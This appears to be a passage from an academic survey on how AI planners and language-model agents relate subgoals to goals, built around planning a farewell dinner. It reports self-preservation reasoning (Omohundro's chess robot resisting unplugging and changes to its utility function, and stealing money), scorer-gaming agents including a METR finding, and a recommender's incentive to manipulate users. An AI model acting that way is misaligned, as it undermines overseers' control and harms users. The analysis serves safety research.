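An abstraction hierarchy can also help an agent revise its goals. Cox and Veloso (1998), in *Goal Transformations in Continuous Planning*, argue that a planner in a changing world often has to modify its goals as well as its plans. The operators include *specialisation*, which replaces a condition with a narrower one, and *generalisation*, which replaces it with a broader one. Others move a goal up or down a scale, or add and remove goals.

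Cox later used these operators in an agent called MIDCA, which builds towers of blocks. Its original goal is for each block to be stably on the one below, which takes one piece of mortar per joint. If mortar is short, the agent can generalise "stably on" to "on" and stack some blocks without it. Each block earns a point and each mortared joint earns another. Over 260 trials, the agent scored equally well with fixed and changeable goals when it had plenty of mortar. When mortar was scarce, it scored higher with changeable goals, and with fixed goals it sometimes scored nothing.

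Specialisation is the clearest example so far of a formal step that specifies an end. Any tower that satisfies "stably on" also satisfies "on", so the step meets Richardson's first condition. But the agent specialises a goal because it has resources to spare, not because it has learned more about what the user wants. This is fairly safe, since the user still gets a tower. Generalising is riskier because the new goal allows outcomes the old one ruled out. If nobody will speak at Ana's dinner, an agent could generalise "dinner with a speech" to "dinner", a change that the manager should decide on.

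The operators also don't label means separately. When a classical planner moves from a goal to the preconditions of an action, that counts as *inserting* a goal. Adding the goal "speech given" because the manager has just asked for a speech would also count as inserting one.

### Paths from a decision to a score

A *causal influence diagram* represents causes directly, whereas the formalisms so far describe them only through preconditions, effects and constraints. It consists of variables joined by arrows, which run from each variable to those it directly influences and never form a loop. Some variables are decisions, some are facts about the world, and some are *utilities*, which measure how well the agent has done.

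In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) use these diagrams to work out which variables an agent might try to control. One of their examples is a program that recommends posts and scores a point for each click. The posts affect the user's opinions, which affect what the user clicks on, so the program may have a reason to manipulate those opinions.

To define this, they ask what would happen if a variable *X* took the value it would have had under some other decision *d*, while everything else still responded to the agent's actual decision. There is an *instrumental control incentive* on *X* if, for every optimal policy, this would change the expected utility:

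E[*U* with *X* as under *d*] ≠ E[*U*]

Both expectations are conditional on what the agent knows when it decides. Everitt and colleagues prove that one can tell from the arrows alone whether such an incentive is possible. A diagram with a single decision *D* allows an instrumental control incentive on *X* if and only if it contains a directed path

*D* → … → *X* → … → *U*

that is, a path from the decision through *X* to a utility. Whether the incentive actually exists depends on the numbers.

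Suppose the manager gives the assistant 6 points for a shared meal and 4 for a speech. If the assistant makes the arrangements, the table is booked, the team eats and Tom speaks. If it does nothing, none of this happens. The paths are:

- arrangements → table booked → meal shared → score
- arrangements → speech given → score

The assistant's best option is to make the arrangements, which earns 10 points. The table shows the effect of setting one variable at a time to the value it would have had if the assistant had done nothing.

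| Variable changed | What follows | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Table booked | No meal, but Tom speaks | 4 |
| Meal shared | No meal, but Tom speaks | 4 |
| Speech given | The team eats without a speech | 6 |
| The score itself | Nothing further | 0 |

The value in every row differs from 10, so the assistant has an instrumental control incentive on all four variables. These include the booking, which is a means, and the meal and the speech, which are parts of the end. The concept is so wide that the assistant has an "instrumental" incentive to control even the utility itself, as the last row shows. Everitt and colleagues accept this for their recommender, which has such an incentive on clicks.

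The breadth does no harm for their purpose of predicting which variables a system might influence, because the system will try to influence the parts of its end as well as the means. The difference between means and parts matters when they redesign the recommender. They suggest scoring it on the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions. This removes the path through the changed opinions, but the program can still recommend posts that the user would like. A designer could similarly remove the assistant's reason to control the booking by letting it hold the dinner elsewhere, but removing the path through the speech would mean no longer asking for a speech.

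A direct arrow to the score doesn't reliably distinguish a constituent from a cause. In the diagram, the meal and the speech have direct arrows to the score and the booking doesn't, but this depends on which variables the modeller includes. If the modeller left out the meal, the booking's arrow would go directly to the score. A direct arrow can also represent a cost, such as a deposit that the manager would rather not pay. The deposit gives the booking a direct effect on the score without making it part of the dinner.

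### Which outcomes does the agent intend?

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, use causal influence diagrams to define what an agent intends. Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome if another action would be just as good with that outcome guaranteed. In their example, Alice waters her plants intending to make them grow, because she would have no reason to water them if they were going to grow anyway. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car as well. He doesn't intend to destroy the car, because guaranteeing its destruction would give him no reason to leave the garage alone.

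People often act for several reasons, none of which would be enough alone. Ward and colleagues therefore look for a set of outcomes that would together make the other action just as good, with no smaller set inside it that would do the same. The agent intends everything in such a set. In the dinner example, the other action is to do nothing:

- Guaranteeing the booking and the speech would make doing nothing worth 10 points, because the meal would follow from the booking.
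- Guaranteeing the meal and the speech would also make it worth 10 points.
- Guaranteeing any one of the three outcomes would earn only 6 points or 4.

So the assistant intends the booking, the meal and the speech. That seems right, since people intend their means, and Ward and colleagues require a definition of intention to reflect this. Their example is a robot that intends to acquire beans and operate an espresso machine in order to fetch coffee. Their graphical criteria for intention are the same as those for an instrumental control incentive. The definition separates means from side effects, as Guizzardi and colleagues did with the pill, but it wasn't designed to separate means from parts.

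A modeller could try a further calculation, based on the bypass test. The score stays at 10 if the meal takes place without a booking but falls to 4 if there is a booking and no meal, so the booking matters only through the meal. Changing the speech in the same way lowers the score by 4 points, and nothing else in the diagram makes up for the loss. The calculation gives the right answer for all three variables in this diagram.

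### When two variables can't vary separately

The calculation fails if the modeller adds a variable for the dinner itself. Suppose "farewell dinner held" is true if and only if the team has shared a meal and someone has given a speech, and the manager awards all 10 points for the dinner. The arrows now run from the meal and the speech to the dinner, and from the dinner to the score. To apply the same calculation to the speech, we set "speech given" to false and "dinner held" to true. The score stays at 10, so the speech looks as dispensable as the booking.

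But no such evening is possible, because a dinner with a speech must include a speech. The model allows it because an *intervention* in a causal model sets a variable to some value by replacing the rule that normally determines it and leaving every other rule as it was. This makes sense for causes. A booked table may not lead to a meal if the kitchen catches fire, and the team may get a meal without a booking if the restaurant finds room for them. But the dinner and the speech don't have separate mechanisms that could be changed one at a time. The philosopher James Woodward calls the general requirement *independent fixability*, meaning that it should be possible to set each variable in a causal model to any of its values, whatever values the others have.

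An arrow from the speech to the dinner breaks this requirement and is also misleading about how the two are related. If the team has eaten, changing "speech given" from false to true changes "dinner held" from false to true, which makes the speech a cause of the dinner by the usual standard for such models.

Each relation rules out different combinations, as the next table shows. The table marks a combination as impossible only if the meanings of the descriptions exclude it.

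| Subgoal and goal | Subgoal without goal | Goal without subgoal |
|---|---|---|
| Table booked; meal shared | Possible | Possible |
| Speech given; dinner with a speech held | Possible | Impossible |
| Restaurant dinner held; dinner held | Impossible | Possible |

The restriction to meaning is essential because something can be necessary in practice and still be only a means. If every restaurant in town required a booking, a restaurant meal without one would be impossible in practice, but the booking would still be a means. Like the meaning test, the comparison classifies Ana's not knowing about a surprise dinner as a constituent of it.

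If a part is optional, as golf is on a holiday, the modeller has to work out the combinations for the narrower goal that includes it, such as a holiday with golf.

### What a typed link would have to record

The simplest way to repair the causal model is to leave out "dinner held" and connect the meal and the speech directly to the score. This restores sensible interventions, but the model no longer links the dinner to its parts. The modeller also has to know which variables are parts before deciding what to leave out. A model that includes the dinner needs more than one type of link.

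A link to a means would work like an ordinary causal arrow. It would need to include the conditions under which the means works, as in Pollack's conditional generation, so that an agent could notice when those conditions no longer held. A link to a constituent would record how the parts make up the whole. Intervening on the speech would automatically update the dinner, and nobody could set the dinner to true without also choosing values for the meal and the speech. A link to a specification would record that the narrower description entails the wider one, as Kautz's abstraction axioms do.

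Each link would also need an exact description of the goal at its upper end. Cooking for Ana would have a causal link to "food on the table" and a constituent link to "a dinner that we have cooked". A single entry for "cooking" couldn't record both links.

It would help to record who chose each constituent and specification, so that the assistant would know whether it could drop the speech without asking. The assistant couldn't learn this from an experiment. It could cancel the speech and observe that seven people still ate together, but only the manager could tell it whether that was the dinner she wanted.

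## When does mixing the two relations change what an agent does?

A formalism that has only one kind of link isn't necessarily confused. Someone who objects to it could be making any of three complaints:

- *Overloading*: the formalism uses one symbol for two relations.
- *Omission*: it leaves out information that a user would need.
- *Wrong inference*: its rules lead to conclusions or actions that suit one relation but not the other.

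Using one word for both relations does no harm by itself. "Sibling" covers both brothers and sisters, and people who use it don't mistake one for the other. Leaving out which relation is meant matters when a decision depends on that information. Only a wrong inference amounts to confusing the two relations.

| | Overloading | Omission | Wrong inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task networks | Yes, in the link from task to subtask | Matters when a plan fails partway through | Not in planning, but in some kinds of replanning |
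| BDI languages | Yes, in the achievement subgoal | Matters when a subgoal fails | Yes, in the usual way of handling failure |
| Options | No, because an option has no link to a goal | Matters if the reward function is incomplete | Only if the agent gets too much extra reward for a subgoal |
| KAOS | Yes, in the refinement link | Matters when people decide what to change | Not in the proofs, but possible when people read the diagram |

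Task networks and KAOS each define one broad relation. In a task network, the subtasks are a permitted way of performing the task, and in KAOS, the subgoals guarantee that the goal holds. Either relation can hold whether the subtasks or subgoals are means or parts, so the planner's plans and the engineer's proofs don't depend on the difference.

BDI languages do worse because their agents usually respond to a failed subgoal by trying another plan, whether the subgoal is a means or a part. If the programmer wrote a garden plan without a speech, the agent can't tell whether a dinner without a speech is acceptable or the programmer just forgot the speech.

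These formalisms mostly don't distinguish means from parts, so it would be unfair to say that they generally confuse the two. Mistakes happen when a program or a person has to act on a link without knowing which relation it expresses.

### When the dinner doesn't go to plan

Suppose the manager has asked for a farewell dinner with a speech, and the assistant plans to hold it at the restaurant. The next table lists four things that could happen and what the assistant should do about each.

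| Event | Booked table (a means) | Speech (a constituent) |
|---|---|---|
| The subgoal's effect already holds | A colleague has booked, so don't ring the restaurant | Ana's old boss gave a speech at the office on Thursday, but the dinner still needs one |
| The goal is achieved another way | The team eats in the garden, so drop the booking | The garden dinner needs a speech too |
| A causal assumption fails | The restaurant gives booked tables to other people, so find another way to get a meal | The speech is still part of the dinner |
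| The subgoal becomes impossible | The restaurant closes, so look elsewhere | Nobody will speak, so ask the manager |

The table shows the result in each formalism. KAOS models don't act, so the last column describes what happens to the proof that the subgoals guarantee the dinner.

| Event | Task network | BDI agent | Agent with options | KAOS proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The subgoal's effect already holds | Skips a goal task, but carries out any other task | Skips the subgoal if it has a success condition | Does whatever will earn the most from now on | Still valid, and the subgoal is satisfied at once |
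| The goal is achieved another way | Keeps to the plan unless something triggers replanning | Keeps the subgoal unless the programmer tied it to a reason | Interrupts the option if another choice is worth more | Still valid, but the garden needs its own proof |
| A causal assumption fails | Stops when an action isn't possible, then replans or repairs the plan | Tries another plan when a step fails | Revises its estimates as it gains experience | Still valid, but one of its premises is false |
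| The subgoal becomes impossible | Tries another method, even one without a speech | Tries another plan, even one without a speech | Settles for the highest reward still available | The statements contradict each other once the model includes the new fact |

The task network and the BDI agent apply the same rules to the booking and the speech. An agent with options treats them differently only if its reward function does. If the manager gives 6 points for the meal and 4 for the speech, the agent will accept a dinner without a speech if nobody will give one. It doesn't need to ask her, because she has already scored that outcome. But if she chose the numbers without thinking about this case, the agent could accept an evening that she would rather have postponed.

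In KAOS, as with the flooded mine, a false causal assumption undermines only the steps that rely on it. In the dinner example, it would undermine the step from "table booked" to "meal shared" but not the step from the meal and the speech to the dinner.

A designer can get the first event right in a task network by choosing task types carefully. Erol and colleagues write goal tasks as "achieve" and compound tasks as "perform". If the assistant has to *achieve* a booked table and *perform* a speech, it won't ring a restaurant where a colleague has already booked, and it won't count Thursday's speech at the office towards the task. The choice can still go wrong, because the plan will include a speech from Tom even if Ana's old boss gives an unplanned one at the dinner.

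SIPE-2, a planner developed at SRI International, has a similar distinction between goals and processes. It can treat a goal as achieved if the goal is already true, which planning researchers call *phantomization*. Ludlow (1994), in *O-PLAN2 VS SIPE-2*, found that it didn't always detect when a goal was already true. In one problem, the two goals were for Nelson to be in Rome and for Carla to have had a ride. Nelson could achieve both by taking Carla with him, but when the goals had no fixed order, SIPE-2 didn't detect that the trip had already achieved the second. It failed on at least nine of 13 such problems, while O-Plan2, a planner from the University of Edinburgh, solved them all. Ludlow suggests that shortcuts in SIPE-2's search caused the failures. So even when a designer has marked a subgoal to be skipped if it already holds, the program still has to detect that it holds.

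### Subtasks that a new plan skips or repeats

When a plan fails, an agent can discard it and make a new one from the current state (*replanning*), or change the part it hasn't yet carried out (*plan repair*). Researchers on plan repair have found cases where a planner wrongly leaves out a subtask, and others where it wrongly refuses to repeat one.

*HTN Plan Repair via Model Transformation* (Höller, Bercher and colleagues) illustrates the danger of replanning with a car in a city centre. The driver owes one toll for each stretch of road used in the centre and pays them all on the way out. The original plan uses three toll roads and ends with three payments. After the first stretch, the driver finds the next road closed. A planner that starts again from the car's current position finds a detour along three more toll roads and adds three payments, so the driver pays for only three of the four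 toll roads used.

The new plan would be correct for a trip that began where the car is now. Starting again is safe if earlier steps matter only for the state they produced. This is usually true of means; a booked table, for example, is equally useful whoever booked it. But here the task is a whole trip, in which the payments have to match the roads. Paying doesn't help the car arrive. Like the bus passenger's ticket, it is part of travelling honestly, and the current state doesn't record the toll already owed. Höller and colleagues point out that a STRIPS model could count the tolls only up to a fixed limit, as with the toasts at Ana's dinner.

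Their solution is to require any repaired plan to start with the actions already carried out, and to require the whole sequence, old actions included, to follow from the original task by the methods. An ordinary task-network planner can find such a plan if they change the problem in three ways:

1. They add a copy of each completed action that is possible only at its original place in the sequence.
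2. They add the unexpected change to the effects of the last copy.
3. They make it part of the goal to have gone through the whole sequence.

A repaired plan for the car must then include four payments. An algorithm that replaced only the failed part of the original task tree would also keep the fourth payment, because that subtask would still be pending in the tree.

This strict definition protects the parts of a task well, but it can prevent an agent from repairing a means. Zaidins, Goldman and colleagues tested it in *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (2025) on problems in which a satellite must calibrate an instrument before observing a target. In one problem, the instrument loses its calibration just before the observation. The obvious remedy is to calibrate it again, but the methods allow calibration only when an observation follows, so they can't produce a plan with two calibrations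 in a row. REWRITE, the program that uses the strict definition, reports that the plan can't be repaired.

The other two programs in the comparison, SHOPFIXER and IPyHOPPER, treat the preparation as a failed task and do it again. They repaired every satellite plan in the test, while REWRITE repaired between 60% and 85%. Repeating the calibration is harmless because it is a means to a good observation, and only its effect matters.

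Their more permissive approach could cause trouble elsewhere. Zaidins and colleagues describe a task whose method consists of steps *a*, *b* and *c*. After *a* and *b*, the agent finds that *c* is impossible. If there is another method, with steps *a*′, *b*′ and *c*′, both programs will accept the sequence

*a*, *b*, *a*′, *b*′, *c*′

and REWRITE will reject it. Suppose Ana's team has eaten at the restaurant when the manager there forbids speeches. If the assistant starts the dinner again with the garden method, the team will get its speech, but only after a second meal. REWRITE would rule this out because neither method includes two meals.

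Zaidins and colleagues conclude that the choice of algorithm should depend on the application. That may not be specific enough, because a single task can include some steps that are safe to repeat, such as the assistant's call to the restaurant, and others that aren't. A repair program that treats every completed step alike will either avoid repeating steps that are safe to repeat or repeat steps that aren't.

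It is also easier to show that keeping the hierarchy helps than to show that labelling its links would. Bansod, Patra and colleagues (2021), in *HTN Replanning from the Middle*, simulated robots that search for injured people after a disaster. After each failure, one program restarted the planner with the original task, and another resumed from the point of failure in the task tree. Of 961 problems that had a solution, the restarting program failed on 493 and the resuming program on 29. But neither program represented which subtasks were means and which were parts. The robots also couldn't skip tasks in this simulation, which could leave them with no way to recover.

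Keeping the hierarchy also doesn't guarantee a small repair. *Replan, Repair, or Edit?* (2026) applies IPyHOPPER to travel itineraries after a disruption. The algorithm first replaces the subtasks of a task above the failed action, and moves further up the tree if that doesn't work. If the restaurant for Ana's dinner is closed, the repair could reach the top of the tree and replace the speech along with the table.

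*Goal reasoning* lets an agent change its goals, as MIDCA did when it stacked blocks without mortar. This worked because the scoring still gave points for those blocks, but if the tower had needed to support something, the same change would have defeated its purpose. When part of a goal becomes impossible, weakening the goal is the right sort of response, but the agent needs to know who has the authority to approve the change.

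### Can the designer supply what is missing?

One defence of the formalisms is that the designer knows why each subtask is there and can write the methods to suit. For the dinner, the designer can put a speech in every method, include a booking only for restaurants, and use "achieve" and "perform" in the right places. Some planners let designers specify more. In O-Plan2, a condition can be a filter on when to use an operator, something the operator establishes and protects, or something that another part of the plan normally provides. O-Plan2 also records which effects satisfy which conditions. According to *An Overview of Hierarchical Task Network Planning* (2014), it uses this record to monitor execution, and the planner SIADEX similarly checks a plan's causal structure while carrying it out.

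When a means fails, the program can use these records to work out which later steps depended on it, but the records don't identify the parts of the task. Using the condition types correctly also takes skill. In 1993, when Ludlow's team asked O-Plan2's developers how the types differed, the developers replied that they were still researching them.

The defence holds as long as execution stays within what the designer foresaw. In the toll example, the designer wrote the rule into the methods, with one payment for each toll road, and every plan made from the start obeyed it. The rule failed when another program restarted the planner halfway through execution. Höller and colleagues consider and reject two ways of leaving the problem to people. The designer could make sure that planning can safely begin from any state, but would have to think about an interruption at every point. The author of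 the program that triggers replanning could have it add the missing toll, but might know nothing about tolls. Höller and colleagues prefer to make the repair system preserve whatever the methods guarantee.

Bansod and colleagues describe the same burden for designers, who have to make restarting work by adding flags and special methods that stop the agent from repeating tasks or going round in circles. The problem gets worse as the model grows. Geier and Bercher also cite an earlier complaint by Kambhampati and colleagues that task networks make an agent less able to deal with situations the author of the methods didn't anticipate. A label on each link would give the agent some guidance when such situations arose.

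### Are success conditions enough?

Another view is that the links don't need labels as long as the top goal states everything required. As with BDI agents, requiring both "meal shared" and "speech given" protects the speech and leaves the means replaceable. This is a strong defence, and a complete goal also prevents the agent from treating the end of its list of steps as success. *Ego2World* (2026), which turns cooking videos into simulated tasks, counts a run as "completed" when no steps are left in the queue, even if the simulator rejected some of them. The paper warns that this status doesn't show whether the run met the task's requirements.

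A condition on the final state isn't always enough to specify an end. It can't distinguish a surprise dinner from one that Ana found out about on Wednesday, or a speech at the dinner from one at the office, unless the modeller adds facts that record what happened earlier. But a planning task can also include constraints that must hold throughout the plan, such as conditions to avoid, as *Two Constraint Compilation Methods for Lifted Planning* (2025) explains. "Ana doesn't know before Friday evening" could be one such constraint.

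With such constraints, the defence holds whenever someone can state the whole end in advance. It works because the goal statement lists the parts separately from the means, which records the distinction without typed links. It doesn't settle what the agent should do when a part becomes impossible. The agent can tell that a dinner without a speech doesn't meet the goal, but not whether the manager would prefer that dinner to none. She could add an order of preference for such cases, or the agent could stop and ask her.

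### Does the difference depend on the level of description?

The third defence is that there is no fixed difference for a formalism to record. Booking a table, for instance, is a means to holding the dinner but part of organising it. If adding a level to the tree can change a step from a means to a part, labelling the step may seem pointless.

This counts against labelling subgoals but not against labelling links, since each link has a definite goal at its upper end. The defence does hold during planning, when the agent has to make the booking whichever level it belongs to. After a failure, though, the agent needs to know which description matches what the manager wants so that it can decide how far up the tree to make changes. Suppose the restaurant closes. If the manager only asked for a dinner, the assistant can ring another restaurant, but if she asked for that one because Ana had her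 first team lunch there, it should ring the manager.

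## How do subgoals written by language models relate to the goal?

If the manager asks an assistant built on a language model to organize Ana's dinner, it will probably start by writing a list, such as "book a table, invite the team, arrange a speech". The list doesn't define how its items relate to the goal, whereas a task network or a KAOS model defines one relation between a goal and the items below it, even if that relation covers both means and parts. Whoever carries out the list has to work out from the wording why each item is there.

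### From a written plan to actions

A common design gives the plan to a ReAct agent, a language model that chooses one action at a time and looks at the result before choosing the next. The plan is part of the text the model reads, so nothing forces the model to follow it. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, measured how often these agents keep to their plans. They tested three models in four environments, which covered websites, software repair and simulated household chores. A rule-based checker matched the steps of each plan to the agent's actions. An agent passed if it carried out every step the checker could match, in the planned order, even if it took other actions in between.

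The pass rate ranged from 12% to 68%, depending on the model and the environment, and was lower for longer plans. On one set of web tasks, DeepSeek-V4 followed 39% of its plans with four or five steps, but only 6% of those with more than ten. Programs that enforced the plan's structure also raised the success rate on the tasks themselves, from 48% to 92% on the household chores and from 36% to 44% on software repair.

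An assistant can fail this check without making a mistake. It would fail if it skipped the booking because the team had moved to the garden, just as it would if it forgot the speech. The checker compares the actions with the plan, and the plan doesn't record which steps are necessary for the goal.

### How ChatHTN uses a language model

ChatHTN is a task-network planner that asks ChatGPT for help when its own methods run out. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues give the example of sending a package to another city. Suppose the planner has methods for trucks but none for planes. It works as follows:

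1. It splits the delivery into a truck journey, a flight and a second truck journey.
2. It uses a method to split the first truck journey into loading, driving and unloading.
3. It has no method for the flight, so it asks ChatGPT for a breakdown. The prompt includes the task, its preconditions and effects, the current state and the available actions.
4. A second prompt asks ChatGPT to restate its answer using only the names of those actions.
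5. The planner adds these actions to its list of tasks, followed by a *verifier task*, and carries on planning.

A verifier task has no effects, and its preconditions are the effects of the task that the planner has just broken down. If ChatGPT's actions don't get the package to the second airport, the verifier task can't be carried out, so the planner rejects the breakdown.

This works only if somebody has stated the effects of each compound task. Xu and Muñoz-Avila (2025), in *Online Learning of HTN Methods for integrated LLM-HTN Planning*, point out that methods normally define what a compound task means. Without a method, the planner would have little to send ChatGPT except the task's name. In ChatHTN, the flight therefore has the stated effect that the package is at the second airport. Methods then serve as advice on how to achieve an effect and no longer define the task.

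Muñoz-Avila and colleagues prove that ChatHTN is *sound*, meaning that in any plan it returns, each action is possible when its turn comes, and each compound task's stated effects hold once its actions are finished. The planner adds verifier tasks after hand-written methods too, because methods that were reliable on their own sometimes led to wrong plans when combined with ChatGPT's suggestions. The proof doesn't guarantee that ChatHTN will find a plan whenever one exists.

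They tested ChatHTN on one problem in each of three domains: package delivery, a household robot, and search and rescue. In each test they removed either one method or all the methods for one task, and gave ChatHTN up to five attempts. It found a plan in every one of these tests, although it needed all five attempts when one of the delivery methods was missing. When they made a problem unsolvable, ChatGPT still suggested actions, but ChatHTN correctly returned no plan. Three problems are too few to estimate how often ChatGPT's suggestions are good, though they do illustrate how the verifier tasks work.

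### What the soundness proof leaves open

Suppose the task is "hold a farewell dinner for Ana", with the stated effects "meal shared" and "speech given". ChatHTN would reject a suggestion that left out the speech. If the modeller had stated only "meal shared", the same suggestion would pass, and the plan would still be sound in the proof's sense. The proof takes the stated effects as given, so it can't show that they describe the dinner the manager wants. It also covers only what is true after each task, not how it became true, unless the effects record that.

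ChatHTN lets a modeller write down what a goal consists in. Some effects depend on an *axiom*, a rule that defines one condition in terms of others. In the household domain, a house is clean if every room in it is clean. A modeller could write that the farewell dinner has taken place if the team has shared a meal and someone has given a speech. The booking might then appear in ChatGPT's breakdown but not in the axiom, and a program could compare the two to find which subgoals are parts of the dinner. But ChatHTN uses axioms only to check conditions, so it would equally accept a rule that the house is clean if the robot has vacuumed it, even though this rule states a usual cause of cleanliness rather than what cleanliness consists in.

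Xu and Muñoz-Avila extend the planner to turn ChatGPT's successful breakdowns into new methods. It works backwards from the effects to find what must hold before the first action, much as a regression planner does, and replaces particular names with variables. A breakdown for rescuing Maria then becomes a method that also works for John. In their experiments, the extended planner called ChatGPT less often and solved at least as many problems.

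The learned method keeps every action in the breakdown, even those that don't contribute to the effects. If ChatGPT's plan for the dinner included a thank-you note to the chef, later dinners planned with that method would include one too. The extended planner also has methods that do nothing when a task's effects already hold. Like goal tasks, these methods suit the booking better than the speech.

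### Goal models written by language models

Language models can also write whole goal models. In *Generative Goal Modeling*, Sharfuddin and Breaux (2025) had GPT-4o extract goals from 34 interviews in which students described how they use websites and apps. For 15 of the interviews, GPT-4o then drew refinement links between the goals. The researchers labelled 550 pairs of goals, some linked by GPT-4o and some not, and their labels matched its output for 72.2% of the pairs. *AI-assisted Script Management for Requirements Elicitation Interviews* (2026) reuses the method and reports that 82% of the refinements in 15 goal models were accurate, as judged by one of its authors.

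To interpret these percentages, we need to know what counted as a correct link. Sharfuddin and Breaux first labelled 50 pairs separately, and their agreement scored only 0.288 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They then wrote four rules and scored 0.711 on another 50 pairs. Three of the rules say when one goal refines another:

- it describes a narrower version of the same activity
- it is a step in the process that the other goal describes
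- it is something the system does to support a person's action.

The first rule describes a specification. A step can be a part or a means, and a supporting function is usually a means. The rules probably helped the researchers agree because they no longer had to decide which of these relations "refinement" meant. So by this standard, a link can be accurate whether the subgoal is a means or a part.

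*Evaluating LLM-Based Goal Extraction in Requirements Engineering* (Arnaudo, Coppola and colleagues, 2026) uses one model to write goals and another to criticise them. If the critic gives a score below 8.5 out of 10, the first model tries again, up to three rounds. The system reached 61% accuracy on low-level goals, which the researchers measured by comparing its wording with goals that people had written for four software projects. The prompt asks for low-level goals that describe "how" the high-level goals will be achieved, and also for the tasks that "compose" them. "How" suggests means and "compose" suggests parts, so the prompt doesn't clearly instruct the model to prefer either.

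Other systems check the structure of the goal model. *QUARE* (Cheng, Kim and colleagues, 2026) has five agents negotiate requirements from different points of view, such as safety and efficiency, and arranges the results as a KAOS goal model. In its example of a self-driving car, the top goal is to keep the vehicle safe. Below it is "safe and efficient" processing of sensor data, and below that are time limits of 30 milliseconds for normal cases and 500 for anomalies. Processing the data well is a means to safety, while the time limits help to specify what "safe and efficient" processing is. The program checks that no goal depends on itself and that every low-level goal has a parent. A goal model can pass both checks even if its subgoals mix means and parts or don't guarantee the goal. *ArgRE* (2026) also builds a structurally valid KAOS graph from negotiated requirements.

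No published study appears to have classified subgoals written by language models as means, constituents or specifications. The closest, *Leveraging LLMs for User Stories in AI Systems* (2025), rates short statements of what users want, written by several models, and flags cases where one statement is a means to the end in another. But it treats this as a quality problem and has no matching category for cases where one statement describes a part of another. More broadly, *An Updated Systematic Mapping Study* (Jambo, Mendonça and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 papers on goal modelling and found a lack of frameworks for validating models generated by AI.

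### Sorting one decomposition

Sharfuddin and Breaux publish part of a goal model that GPT-4o wrote for an email application. It includes three links that are useful to compare:

- *Daily check*: from "Check emails daily" to "Check email for important information daily"
- *AI summary*: from "Understand key points and summarize received emails" to "Summarize emails using an AI assistant"
- *Organising*: from "Organize and classify incoming emails" to "Understand key points and summarize received emails".

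The table applies the four tests to each link, assuming that the user wants the narrower version of the daily check but doesn't mind who or what writes the summaries.

| Test | Daily check | AI summary | Organising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | Holds by meaning | Holds by meaning for summarising, but needs causal laws for understanding | Needs causal laws |
| Bypass | Still matters | No longer matters if a colleague writes the summaries | No longer matters if a filter sorts emails by sender |
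| Distinctness | Same activity | Same activity as summarising, but separate from understanding | Separate activity |
| Breakdown | Ask the user | Find another way to summarise | Find another way to sort |

The daily check is a specification, because checking email every day for important information includes checking it every day. The AI summary is partly a specification and partly a means. Using an AI assistant is one way of summarising emails, but it is a means to understanding them, because someone could read a summary and still miss the point. The bypass and breakdown results for this link would change if the user specifically wanted an AI assistant.

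In the third link, summarising an email is better classified as a means to sorting it, because a summarised email can still be in an unsorted inbox. GPT-4o wrote in a code comment that understanding and summarising "are ways to organize", which would make them specifications. The goal of summaries came from the user's interview, but GPT-4o added the goal of organising emails as a reason for it, because the prompt asked for a few implied goals to group the others. A developer who trusted the diagram might replace the summaries with automatic folders, and so remove something the user wanted for a different reason.

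Some lists of subgoals are much easier to sort into means and specifications of the goal. *SCOPE* (2025) gives a model's subgoals for crafting black terracotta in a text game: have eight pieces of terracotta, one black dye, and eight pieces of black terracotta. The first two are means, and the third is the goal with a number added.

### Finding out what counts as success

The developer could avoid the mistake with the email folders by asking the user what the summaries are for. *Diagnosing Capability Gaps in Fine-Tuning Data* (2026) describes a system that asks such questions before it writes subgoals. Someone who wants a program to answer medical questions might have to say which specialties it should cover and what safety warnings it should give. The answers specify the goal, and the model uses them to write the subgoals.

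People may also need to see some means before they know what they want. In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026), users state the goals they are aware of, look at sample plans, and can then add more goals. Ana's manager might see a plan for the dinner with the speech at eleven at night, realise that she wants everyone to be able to catch the last train, and specify the goal further.

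A prompt can explicitly require a language model to specify a goal. *LLM-to-Flow Distillation* (2026) uses a language model to set temporary goals for a program that generates scientific candidates. When the model tightens a goal, it must "retain every operative requirement of the current goal". If it does, anything that satisfies the new goal also satisfies the old one, which is Richardson's first condition. But the final goal is fixed from the start, so the model isn't working out what that goal is. It chooses temporary goals that the generator can learn from, and these are means to the final goal even when each one specifies the one before.

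An agent may need causal means to find out what its goal consists in. If the assistant doesn't know whether the manager wants a speech at the dinner, it may have to call her. The call fails the bypass test, since a note from her would do just as well. Even if the speech turns out to be part of the dinner, finding this out is only a means to holding the right dinner. An agent that needs to clarify its goal may therefore have reason to seek access to people or documents, and time to wait for answers, before it has chosen any other means.

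The agent might instead investigate how someone will judge its work. Suppose the manager plans to check only the restaurant bill. Knowing this is of little use to an assistant that wants to give Ana a good send-off, but one that only wants the manager to mark the task as done could use it to skip the speech. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, judged in August 2026 that OpenAI agents under evaluation had acted mainly to understand how the scorer worked, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

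An agent might study the scorer to find out what the user wants, or because it wants a high score regardless of what the user wants, so studying the scorer doesn't by itself show which goal the agent has. In a simple task, a researcher could distinguish these goals by telling the agent that the scorer ignores something the user asked for, and seeing whether the agent still does it.

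## Why are some subgoals predicted for almost any goal?

An assistant that has to ask the manager what she wants must be running when she answers and when it books a table. A system with a completely different job, such as playing chess, must also be running to do that job. Several researchers have concluded from examples like these that advanced AI systems with very different ends would adopt some of the same subgoals, known as *convergent instrumental subgoals*.

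### From a chess robot to a general thesis

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone designs against them. His usual example is a chess-playing robot. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), the robot has a utility function that scores outcomes by how many games it wins against good players. Unplugging the robot would stop it from winning more games, so it has a reason to prevent that. Changing its utility function to reward checkers as well would make it play less chess, so it has a reason to resist that too. More computing power would help it win, as would money for chess books and tutors, and nothing in the utility function counts against stealing that money.

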